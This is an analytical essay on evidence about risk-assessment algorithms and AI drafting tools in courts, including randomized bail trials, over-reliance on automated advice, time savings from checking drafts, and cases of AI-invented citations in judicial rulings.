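The reasoning does not transfer easily to judges. *OQ v Land Hessen* was not about a court, and a separate EU directive generally governs the use of personal data in criminal cases. Even by analogy, the Dane County recommendation would probably fall short of the "almost all cases" that the German court found, because judges there departed from it slightly more than 30% of the time. A high rate of agreement would not settle the question either, because judges who studied every file might still agree with an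 accurate tool in 95% of cases, and a court looking only at the totals could not tell them apart from judges who had read nothing.

The EU's AI Act focuses instead on how developers design a system. Article 14 will require high-risk systems, including some that courts use, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and it lists automation bias as something the overseers should know about. Knowing about it will not help much if they have no time to check a recommendation. In Edinburgh, Vos said that the effect of Article 14 and Article 22 on the courts would become clear only over time, and that there might be pressure to amend them.

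### A thousand recommendations

Vos returned to the problem in Sydney in August. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) says the most difficult question for him is where to draw the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions. He had asked several chatbots whether machine-made judgments infringe the rule of law. All of them said that such judgments might, but that machine-assisted judgments did not raise the same issues.

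Vos is less confident. He thinks a judge's use of AI for legal research probably poses no rule-of-law problem, but the same programs can also answer the question the judge has to decide. He mentions a Chinese model for criminal sentencing that keeps a human in the process, and wonders how carefully judges will check such advice as they come to trust it.

That doubt leads Vos to predict, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Vos*, that costs and lack of time will "inevitably" make a judge who faces 1,000 machine recommendations approve them. He offers no experiment in support, and "inevitably" is a strong word given how many recommendations judges in Dane County still reject. But those judges had a hearing for each defendant, while Vos is imagining a court that relies on the machine's speed, where reading every file would bring back the queue. He expects that AI won't advise judges on outcomes in common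 law countries for some time, and that its use will start slowly and perhaps spread quickly after that.

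## What happens when judges receive recommendations

American courts have used risk scores for years, so researchers can test part of Vos's prediction that busy judges will approve whatever a machine proposes. Two experiments randomly assigned which cases came with a recommendation, and judges in both rejected a good deal of the advice. It is harder to tell whether the advice improved their decisions, because a court never learns how many of its decisions were wrong.

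### The outcomes that courts never see

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and detains the other 30. Police rearrest 14 of the 70 before trial, so she made at least 14 mistakes. Detaining someone who would have avoided arrest if released is also a mistake, but nobody knows how many of the 30 would have, so her total could be anywhere from 14 to 44.

Researchers can observe misconduct after release only among people whom a judge released, and the judge picked those people because they looked safe. This is called the selective labels problem. Detained defendants may differ from released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have noticed something that the score leaves out. If she detained a man because he had threatened a witness, he was probably more dangerous than other people with his score. A researcher who fills in the missing outcome by assuming he would have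 behaved like them will make the judge look needlessly harsh.

Assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released can determine whether judges appear to do worse than an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues compared bail judges in a large American city with the algorithm that advised them. They tried two extreme assumptions, that every detained defendant would have misbehaved and that none would. Between the two, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

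Random assignment gives researchers a way round the problem. If a court shows the recommendation in a random half of its cases, both halves should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved, so a clear difference in errors must come from the advice. If a court instead assigns cases to judges at random, as in Philadelphia and Miami, researchers can estimate how the people a strict judge detains would have behaved from similar people whom a lenient colleague released. (Some defendants would be detained by anyone, and for them researchers still have to guess.)

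### How far judges follow the advice

The Dane County trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. According to *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017), an article in the Harvard Law School magazine The Practice, software released the printout for even-numbered cases and suppressed it for odd-numbered ones. A single commissioner, the judicial officer who runs first appearance hearings, handled the vast majority of the cases. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also saw the printout (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*), so any effect includes the influence of any arguments they based on it.

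The Utah trial covered the four counties where judges set release terms from a file, without a hearing. It randomised people, so anyone arrested twice stayed in the same group. The published analysis uses 9,855 first arrests, while the analysis of the Dane County trial uses 1,891, about 40% of that trial's cases.

Researchers in both places know what the PSA recommended even when the judge never saw it. The table below reworks the counts and percentages in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* for Dane County and in the Utah paper by Imai and colleagues. "Release" here means an order that does not require cash bail.

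| | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Release when the PSA advised it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Release when the PSA advised against it | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| Release in all cases | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |

The Dane County commissioner's orders matched the tool's recommendation in 76% of cases where the commissioner saw the printout and 70% of cases where it stayed hidden, so the 76% match rate alone does not show heavy reliance on the tool. The commissioner and the formula both used the person's criminal record, and in most cases the commissioner ordered a signature bond and the formula recommended one. Even if cash bail had been assigned at random in both the orders and the recommendations, at their actual rates, the two would have matched 57%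 of the time.

A judge agrees with a recommendation when her order matches it, whatever her reasons, but she defers to it only when it changes what she orders. Measuring deference therefore requires a comparison with cases in which judges did not receive the recommendation. In the Dane County trial, deference amounted to about six cases in 100. This is a net figure, since a few orders may have moved away from the recommendation while more moved towards it. In the trial's table, orders matched the recommendation in 70% of cases where judges did not receive the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead give 70% as the rate for cases where judges did receive it.

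The Utah judges agreed with the PSA much less often than the Dane County commissioner did, but access to the PSA raised agreement by about the same amount in both places. Agreement rates alone would therefore give the false impression that the commissioner relied on the tool far more.

In Utah, showing judges the PSA raised the release rate from 20% to 28% when the tool advised release, but made almost no difference when it advised against release. The paper reports that 52.7% of cases without the PSA ended in cash bail although the tool would have advised release. This figure is easy to misread because it is a share of all the cases without the PSA. Among only the cases where the tool advised release or would have done so, judges ordered cash bail 80% of the time without seeing the advice and 72% of the time when they saw it.

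These judges worked in conditions similar to those that worry Vos, yet they rejected nearly three-quarters of the recommendations to release. That is strong evidence against the idea that judges automatically follow a risk score. It may not show much independence of mind, though, because when the judges departed from the advice they were mostly harsher, and a needlessly harsh order is rarely discovered.

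Averages can also hide the cases in which advice matters most. The 22-year-old in the invented Dane County case scored 5 for a new arrest. Across the full trial, Griffin and colleagues found that people with this score received a signature bond in 58% of cases without the printout and 45% with it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19% to 30%. The printout slightly changed who received signature bonds, but the commissioner did not become harsher overall, since each half of the smaller sample contained exactly 705 of them.

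### Sentencing and elections

Virginia introduced a recommendation with higher stakes. From 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug crimes, theft or fraud who had no violent record and whose sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. The score was meant to identify the quarter least likely to be convicted of another felony. Staff ticked a box on those people's sentencing forms to recommend "alternative punishment", usually probation or a shorter time in jail.

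To measure the recommendation's influence, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people who scored just low enough to receive it with people who just missed it. The two groups were almost equally risky, so a sharp difference in sentences at the cutoff must come from the recommendation. People who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

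This effect is larger than the Dane County average, although it applies only to people near the cutoff. Even so, fewer than half of those who received the recommendation avoided the sentence that the guidelines proposed. Prosecutors are partly responsible for both figures, because most felony convictions in Virginia follow a guilty plea, often with a negotiated sentence, and the score is already available during the negotiation.

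Stevenson and Doleac also found that courts appeared to use the score less over time. They take this as a sign that judges did not find the score useful. Automation bias should produce the opposite pattern, with judges checking a tool's output less as they become familiar with it.

Judges' deference to recommendations can rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as elections. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Rates of misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra deference apparently did little for the public.

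### Whether decisions improve

For a Dane County bail order, the trial's analysts count two kinds of error. The commissioner can give a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, or set cash bail for someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. Nobody sees the second kind happen. The counts in the first analysis by Imai and colleagues show how randomisation nevertheless lets researchers measure a change in it. These are the results for new arrests:

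| Per 100 cases | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Cash bail | 25.2 | 25.6 |

Some people in the bottom row would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but nobody knows how many. However, case numbers determined who was in which column, so both columns should contain the same total number of such people, apart from chance. In the right-hand column, 0.7 more of them per 100 cases got a signature bond, so 0.7 fewer got cash bail they did not need. Failed signature bonds also fell by 1.1, so the PSA seems to have prevented nearly two errors in every 100 cases.

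Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The same calculation gives results slightly unfavorable to the PSA for missed court dates and for violent arrests. After adjusting for differences between defendants, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found no significant change in errors for any of the three outcomes.

The complete data led to the same conclusion. Griffin and colleagues report new arrests in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. They also found no significant effect on missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or racial fairness. The county had adopted the PSA partly because officials worried about racial disparities, so the fairness result disappointed the tool's supporters. It also removed the fear that the tool would make those disparities worse.

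Griffin and colleagues think there are two likely explanations. The PSA may have sorted people badly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but behave if the court required cash. If so, the commissioner's choice made no difference to the conduct of the other 95%, and even perfect forecasts could have prevented very little misconduct.

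This also shows a weakness in counting errors. Cash bail for a man who would miss court with or without it counts as a correct decision, even though it achieves nothing. In the Utah paper, Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would compare how the same person would behave under each possible order. The score would distinguish people whom cash bail keeps out of trouble, people it does not affect, and people it makes more likely to offend. They describe the method but do not build a score for any court.

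In Utah, the extra releases did not clearly lead to more arrests. The paper's figures imply that police arrested about 16% of people again within two years when the judge had not seen the PSA, and about 17% when the judge had. That difference could well be due to chance. If so, the advice spared roughly five more people in every 100 from cash bail without making the public noticeably less safe. Whether those decisions were better depends on how much one values release for its own sake.

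### Judges with other aims

In Virginia, too, judges changed their sentences without a clear public benefit. After the state introduced the tool, low-scoring people went to jail less often and high-scoring people more often, but the total stayed the same. Crime should have fallen if courts had become better at jailing the people most likely to reoffend, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Their 2024 journal version still reports no detectable gain in public safety and no drop in incarceration rates.

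This is partly because judges were refusing to use age, one of the best predictors in the formula. Young people reoffend more, so they receive high scores, but judges have long been lenient with them because they regard the young as less blameworthy. The tool raised young defendants' chance of jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

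A judge who rejects a recommendation and gives a 19-year-old probation may know that the defendant is likely to steal again and still think prison would be unjust. It would be odd to call every such refusal a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that some earlier research overestimated how badly judges predict, because it treated decisions like this one as bad forecasts. They expect judges to show the same reluctance at bail hearings, even where the law allows them to consider only risk.

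The tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges used their discretion to be more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores.

A second Virginia tool, meant to make judges stricter, had almost the opposite effect. It allowed longer sentences for people convicted of sex offences if they scored above certain cutoffs, and it gave judges no new reason to impose shorter ones. Average sentences for rape nevertheless fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection when they wanted to be lenient, much as the recommendations in Kentucky may have done.

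### Whether the tool would do better alone

The Dane County evidence suggests that when judges reject much of the advice and results do not improve, it is not because they are rejecting good advice. The trial had no group in which the PSA alone determined the decision, but the researchers knew its recommendation in each case. When the commissioner gave a signature bond despite a recommendation of cash bail, they could see how the person behaved. When the commissioner required cash bail despite a recommendation of a signature bond, they could not see how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so they calculated the best and worst results that following the PSA could have produced.

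Even at its best, the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail much more often than the commissioner did. The difference was especially large for non-white defendants. For violent arrests, the PSA would also have made significantly more errors in total.

How much this matters depends on how one weighs the errors. With violent arrests as the outcome, the commissioner clearly does better than the PSA if a needless demand for cash is at least about a third as bad as a signature bond that ends in a violent arrest. Many people would say that the violent arrest is ten times worse, and the results are inconclusive at that weighting. The PSA did not clearly do better at any weighting the researchers tried.

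Angelova and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using decisions from October 2016 to March 2020. To measure skill at spotting risk separately from leniency, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct that followed with what would have followed from releasing the 80% with the lowest algorithmic scores. The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%, and nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance when they overrode the algorithm.

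The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Dane County study judged the PSA by its actual recommendations, which called for cash bail in over a third of cases, while the commissioner set it in a quarter. Some of the tool's apparent error therefore comes from the threshold that local officials chose. Angelova and colleagues removed the threshold's effect by holding the release rate equal. They also studied a better-fitted tool, which its designers had tested on defendants from the same city and updated several times. Their study covered many judges, while the Dane County figures mostly describe one commissioner, who may have been good at the job.

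The 10% of judges in that city who beat the algorithm were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement, but they were no more experienced or lenient. They overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues and for defendants with similar scores, so the difference lay in facts that the tool did not use. The better judges gave more weight to warning signs that a pretrial officer had noted, such as a threat to someone in the community, while the weaker ones gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. When a survey asked what mattered in setting money bail, the weaker judges put far more emphasis on race, and the better ones on mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

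The researchers then trained a program to copy each group's release decisions using only the recorded facts. The copy of the weaker judges outperformed them. It kept their general approach but dropped whatever impressions had swayed them from case to case. The better judges outperformed their copy, which suggests that they had learned something useful from the file or the hearing.

A rule requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would have improved most of these judges' decisions but worsened those of the best. A court could in theory restrict only the weaker judges, but it would first need years of outcomes and an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released. It would also have to tell most of its judges that the algorithm made better decisions than they did.

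### The size of the possible gain

Much of the hope for algorithms at bail hearings comes from the New York simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues that Winter cites. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its machine learning program could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with as many people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. In the study, "crime" mainly meant missed court dates.

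The simulation also suggests that judges have trouble telling high-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. They released defendants with a 75% risk of misconduct almost as readily as defendants with a 48% risk. Stricter judges detained extra people from every level of risk, including many who were fairly safe, rather than just more of the riskiest.

These numbers show what would have happened if the program had made the decisions, not what judges would have done with its advice. The judges in Virginia and Utah ignored most of the recommendations they disliked. The gains also depend on assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such mistakes improved the results,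 but letting it make every decision helped or harmed depending on how one weighed crime against detention.

The strongest case for an algorithm is therefore narrower than it appears from the headline figures. Some judges are bad at predicting, and a well-fitted formula would beat them. Giving them its recommendations would not necessarily make them better, since the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city already received algorithmic recommendations.

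### Modest effects and the fear of over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the whole body of research that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They base this on the Dane County result, the frequent overrides in several places and the declining use of the score in Virginia. They want lawyers to worry less about automation bias.

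Older evidence looked more encouraging for the tools. Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found that the tools were associated with lower incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and lower reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). If a court had been jailing half its defendants, an odds ratio of 0.63 would bring that down to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues considered the evidence weak. A county that adopts a risk score often changes other things in the same year, such as its bail rules or pretrial services, so a before-and-after comparison cannot easily isolate the effect of the score.

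The conclusion that effects are modest fits the trials better, but it is too broad for recommendations in general, since Kentucky's changed bail decisions much more. The legislature backed Kentucky's recommendation, which favored leniency, while Dane County's was one sheet of paper from the clerk's office. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also mainly cover research up to 2025, before the Utah paper, in which the effect on release was substantial relative to how rarely those judges released anyone.

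The trials rule out only the crudest form of over-reliance, in which judges sign whatever the PSA recommends. A judge also relies too much on a tool when she follows advice she would have rejected if she had checked it, and that could happen in a small share of cases without affecting the average much. The Dane County analysts tested something close to this when they examined whether the commissioner rejected the right recommendations. They found that seeing the PSA brought no significant improvement.

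Judges may rely little on these scores for a simpler reason. A printout that lists a few old convictions gives an experienced judge little that she could not see in the record. She might rely much more on a tool that offered something she could not easily get for herself.

### From scores to draft rulings

A language model can read a long file and draft a result along with the reasons for it. None of the trials described here gave a judge such a draft. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi leave document generation out of their review and point out that risk scores are easier to test than legal opinions, because researchers can check the scores against new arrests or missed court dates.

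The Dane County researchers tested a language model without a judge. They gave Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the commissioner did. The model was not given the officer's statement or what the lawyers said, and newer models may well do better, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate a current system would be.

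The researchers also told the model to follow each answer with a detailed explanation, so every needless order of cash bail would have come with an argument for it. That makes the output more like a draft ruling than a PSA printout. A judge might have found the argument persuasive, or might have recognized a bad argument and rejected the order more confidently than she could have rejected a number. No judge read the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show which would have happened.

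There are two reasons to expect drafts to influence judges more than scores do. The Dane County commissioner could reject a recommendation with no extra work, by ordering a signature bond instead of cash bail, but a judge who rejects a draft has to write the ruling herself. Also, Virginia's judges apparently lost interest in a score that told them little, whereas a drafting tool that saves an afternoon is worth keeping even if the outcomes it recommends are poor. Judges would then be much less likely to stop consulting a tool that gives bad advice, which is the usual protection against a bad adviser.

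A judge may also have fewer good reasons to disagree with a draft. The best judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm because they used facts it had not been given. A model given the whole file already has the hospital letter and the note about the threat. Judges might then agree with it far more often than they agreed with the PSA without being any less careful. But a judge can correct one paragraph of a draft and keep the rest, whereas she can only accept or reject a recommendation of cash bail. High agreement would be even harder to interpret than it was in Dane County.

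Researchers could get a clearer answer by giving judges invented cases. One group would decide with a sound draft, another with a draft that leaves out a decisive fact, and a third with only the file. If judges with the flawed draft reached the wrong result more often than judges with no draft, they would have deferred to bad advice, and agreeing with the sound drafts would not make that acceptable. A court could also test drafts in real cases by withholding them when the case number is odd.

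## Whether automated advice saves time once it is checked

A program can draft a ruling in seconds, but the judge must check it, and an error she misses can add time later through corrections or an appeal. An American judge told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that a draft "always reduces the time, as opposed to starting from scratch". That is plausible for the writing itself, but whether a draft saves time on the whole case depends on how much of the judge's time went into writing and on what she does with the draft.

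### A thousand files

Suppose a judge has 1,000 small disputes to decide on paper and spends an hour on each without a tool. With a tool, she gets a draft ruling for each and can check the draft and the file, check only the draft, or sign it unread. These numbers are invented.

| Minutes per file (invented) | No tool | Check everything | Check only the draft | Sign unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tool | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
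| Reading the file | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighing the case | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Writing the reasons | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading and correcting the draft | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Looking up its citations | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total minutes** | **60** | **54** | **18** | **3** |
| **Hours for 1,000 files** | **1,000** | **900** | **300** | **50** |

A judge saves 950 hours if she signs the tool's drafts without reading them, but only 100 if she checks everything. She still spends 40 minutes reading and weighing each case, and the tool only replaces 20 minutes of writing with 14 minutes of running it, correcting the draft and looking up citations.

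If she then stops opening the files, she saves another 600 hours, 500 from reading and 100 from weighing. No part of the work has become faster, so the court gains this time only because she no longer deliberates.

The tool saves more time when writing takes up most of the hour. If reading and weighing took 10 minutes each and writing took 40, a judge who checked everything would save 26 minutes per file.

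Errors add time later. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. A full check catches 30 of them, while checking only the draft catches 10, mostly invented citations. The judge makes 10 serious errors when she works without the tool. If every remaining error is later discovered and takes 10 hours of court time to correct, the totals rise to 1,100 hours without the tool, 1,000 with a full check, 600 if she checks only the draft and 450 if she signs unread.

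Signing off on the tool's advice without reading it is still the fastest option. For it to lose its time advantage over working without a tool, each error would have to take up about 32 hours of the court's time, or about 127 hours if only a quarter of errors came to light. The prospect of appeals therefore gives a busy court little reason to check, because the parties bear the consequences of errors that nobody notices.

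### What courts have measured

Vos gives no figures for how much time AI saves judges in China, Brazil and Argentina. A randomised trial in Pakistan provides better evidence, which The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* calls the strongest experimental evidence yet on whether AI can make government institutions more productive. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases at the end of 2024 and has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales.

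Researchers from ETH Zurich, Imperial College London and the New Economic School divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, a language model tool for judges, and training in how to use it. The second received the tool and a general course on law and technology, and the third, a control group, received only the general course.

According to Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), judges with specific training resolved 6.3% more cases. If they worked the same hours as before, a case that used to take an hour took about three and a half minutes less. That is a real gain for a country with so few judges, but it is much closer to the "check everything" column above than to the others. Judges with specific training also used the tool much more, logging in 56 times on average over the study, while those who had only the general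 course logged in 10 times and tended to give up after about a month.

The researchers also measured quality by having GPT-5-mini, a language model, compare judgments from before and after the training. It rated the later one better 59% of the time. Two Pakistani lawyers who looked at 90 pairs agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%). The writing apparently did not get worse, but a judge can write well without reading the whole file, and comparing two judgments would not reveal that. The researchers' estimated return of $38.50 per dollar spent counts judicial costs but leaves out what a party loses from a wrong decision.

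In England and Wales, the largest official claim concerns not judges but probation officers, who supervise offenders outside prison and use Justice Transcribe to record meetings and write summaries. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) gives an indicative saving of 25,000 hours between October 2025 and February 2026. The ministry multiplied 150,000 meetings by 10 minutes, which probation staff had suggested as "a broad operational assumption". It did not time anyone working with and without the tool. It also states that the estimate does not account for the quality of the summaries, so the estimate may leave out the time officers spend correcting bad ones.

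By June, the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* claimed that the tool could free up 18,750 calendar days a year. If a calendar day means 24 hours, that is 450,000 hours, or 2.7 million meetings at 10 minutes each. The ministry was giving the tool to every probation officer, so use would grow, but the claim is a projection.

The claims for courts are vaguer. The ministry's Justice AI Unit reports less administrative work for judges and "faster preparation of decisions" in early results from the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, a tribunal that hears appeals against decisions such as refusals of asylum. Solicitor News reports that the government has also described the accuracy of the tribunal's 2025 transcription tests as strong. But in March 2026 the courts minister told Parliament that her department had published no estimate of the time saved by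 transcribing hearings with AI (Sackman, 2026, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*).

The evaluation planned for another pilot, in which AI helps staff schedule hearings, is more promising. Sackman has said that the courts service will look at accuracy and "associated rework" as well as reductions in administrative effort. Counting rework would include the second and third kinds of time in the result. The Law Society wants the government to evaluate its planned Crown Court assistants thoroughly and publish the outcome, according to LBC's *AI assistants to be rolled out to Crown Courts*.

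### Transcribing, summarising and anonymising

HMCTS (2026), the courts service for England and Wales, lists transcription, case summarisation, search and anonymisation as the uses of AI it is exploring. None of these involves deciding who should win a case, and a judge can often check the output more easily than a legal conclusion, though how much more easily varies a good deal.

A judge who doubts a sentence in an automated transcript can replay a few seconds of the recording, and she needs to do so only for the sentences that matter. Checking the whole transcript would take at least as long as the hearing did. Errors may be more common for some speakers than others, because the software can mishear accents and minority languages. Some errors are also easy to miss, since a witness's answer can lose a "not" and still be grammatical. For judges who now take notes by hand, the fair comparison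 is with those notes, which also have gaps.

Not all of the saving would go to judges. Contractors currently produce Crown Court transcripts. Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records* reports that a new study will test whether Justice Transcribe can meet the required accuracy standards in less time and at lower cost. Sackman gives openness, not speed, as the main reason for transcribing hearings. New Law Journal quotes a solicitor who expects the research to explore how to verify and guarantee accuracy.

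Summaries can save more time, since testimony may run to thousands of pages over many days. *Judging AI*, an article in a Duke University journal for judges, describes the usual summaries of such material as useful but slow and expensive to produce. If a summary gives a page number for each statement, the judge can check any of them quickly, but page numbers do not reveal an omission, such as the missing hospital letter. A summary therefore saves the most time when the judge would have read everything anyway and uses it to find passages in the testimony.

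Anonymising is the easiest of the three to check, because the judge wrote the text. Birss has described how English judges do it, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). The judge writes the judgment in the normal way, and the tool then suggests details to remove, which she can accept or reject. Some judges found that it picked out combinations of harmless-looking facts that could identify someone. A missed detail is serious, though, because the court cannot undo the disclosure once it has published a child's name.

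Birss also uploads his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to look for inconsistencies. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that he told a London audience the check takes seconds and is not always right, but improves his judgments. This is close to the use Hendrickx suggests, and it probably adds a few minutes to each case.

### The efficiency paradox

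Some critics think AI will make courts slower overall. *The Efficiency Paradox of Judicial AI*, a MediaLaws blog post prompted by Slovenia's nationwide introduction of automatic transcription in courts, gives four reasons.

The most immediate reason automated advice may not save time is that it has to be checked. Tools need suitable data, which courts may not have (Belgium publishes only 1% of its case law), and people must keep testing them as language and law change. A judge who uses a draft should verify its facts, references and reasoning. According to the post, this may take longer in a complex or sensitive case than writing the decision by hand. In the invented example, writing by hand takes 20 minutes, while running the tool, correcting the draft and looking up citations takes 14. The tool would be slower if those steps took more than 20 minutes.

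Using the tool may also create more work later. Judges may have to explain the tool's part in a decision as well as their own reasoning. They may lose the skills they need to spot a bad draft, and so become slower at checking. People who distrust the tool may appeal more often.

Courts have assumed the benefits of AI rather than demonstrated them, as the post fairly argues, but most of the costs it describes are also assumed. The Pakistani trial is evidence against the strong version of the paradox, since the trained judges became somewhat faster rather than slower. It is much weaker evidence about loss of skill, which could take years to appear. The prediction about appeals is based on a remark by Sir Robert Buckland about fully automated courts, but litigants may be less suspicious when a judge still makes the decision.

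Litigants' use of AI also takes up court time. Vernier (2026), in *L'IA et les tribunaux*, reports the views of Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court. She finds that people without lawyers now file clearer and better organised documents, which helps judges, but that more of the cases they cite do not exist. A judge may now have to check every authority in a document. Paquette thinks AI lets habitual litigants with groundless claims waste ten times as much time as before, although she calls her observations impressionistic.

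Justice David Masuhara of British Columbia describes the same extra caution in National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*. He can dismiss an obvious fake quickly, but a well-developed argument that he has never heard before takes longer because it may be original or baseless. He now asks for the full text of the decisions that parties rely on, since a whole decision is harder to invent than a case name.

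Canadian decisions that mention misuse of AI rose from 8 in 2024 to 104 in 2025 and 146 in 2026 up to 24 September, according to a database cited in Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves. National Magazine points out that these are only the cases that someone caught and a judge wrote about.

### When the checking fails

Judges have issued false citations too. On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss an investor lawsuit against the company CorMedix. Three weeks later a defence lawyer told him in a letter that the opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotations, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals withdrew it the next day. He issued a corrected opinion with the same result in late August,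 as Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports, so the parties waited about eight weeks longer for a reliable ruling.

Neals (2025) wrote to the federal courts' administrators that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers. Staff then put an early draft on the public record before the usual review.

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued an equally faulty order on 20 July 2025, temporarily restraining state officials in a case brought by a teachers' federation. He replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked him to correct it. Wingate (2025) similarly explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a first draft, and that the draft reached the public record without a final review. The errors in the two orders included misquoted state law and references to people who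 did not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

Both judges already used software to check citations, and it would probably have caught the invented ones. An invented case is among the easiest errors to find, because anyone can look it up. These incidents are therefore good evidence that a court can skip even an easy check, but we can learn little from them about what happens when a judge does check a draft.

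Under Wingate's remedy, the saved time goes to checking. A second law clerk now reviews every draft independently before it reaches him, and his staff print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. In the invented example, even a six-minute second review per file would use up all 100 hours the tool saved.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025), a law blog post, predicts that some judges will not do such checks. It advises litigants to examine any decision against them for invented material, since that is cheaper than an appeal. The advice is sensible for someone with a lawyer, but it moves the checking from the court to the losing party. The court's figures would then show a saving even if the total work had grown.

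Canada's best-known case is a commercial fraud decision of the Quebec Superior Court that led to a judgment of more than $120 million. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that the decision referred to cases that did not exist, according to Global News. The defendants have appealed, alleging that it cites invented decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. Many people suspect that the judge used AI, but nobody has confirmed it.

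A Quebec arbitration shows how much time can be lost when checking fails. On 8 August 2025 an arbitrator rejected a claim for $1.225 million in back payments from the province's health authority. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that he cited three non-existent court cases, a fake academic article and a non-existent arbitral award. The Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). The parties lost more than eight months and had to start again.

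The judge held that the arbitrator had given up his own power to decide. Someone commenting under the arbitrator's name below Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) disputes this, saying that he wrote the whole award himself and that the reasoning was complete before the references were added. If so, he did deliberate, and the parties lost the award over citations he did not need.

### Human errors, better tools and samples

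Winter's complaint that critics compare tools with perfection applies to drafts too. Clerks misread cases and tired judges overlook documents, so the invented example gives the judge 10 errors of her own. A real comparison requires both error rates, which are hard to get. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) knows of incidents in which judges took action over suspected AI use in parties' filings, but it does not systematically track them nationally.

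The tools are also improving. Lawfare describes a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of other professors in roughly 75% of comparisons. The reviewers rated 3.5% of the AI answers harmful, along with some of the human answers. The study used common hypothetical questions, not case files with missing letters, but a court that ignores such results will misjudge what it gives up by not using the tools.

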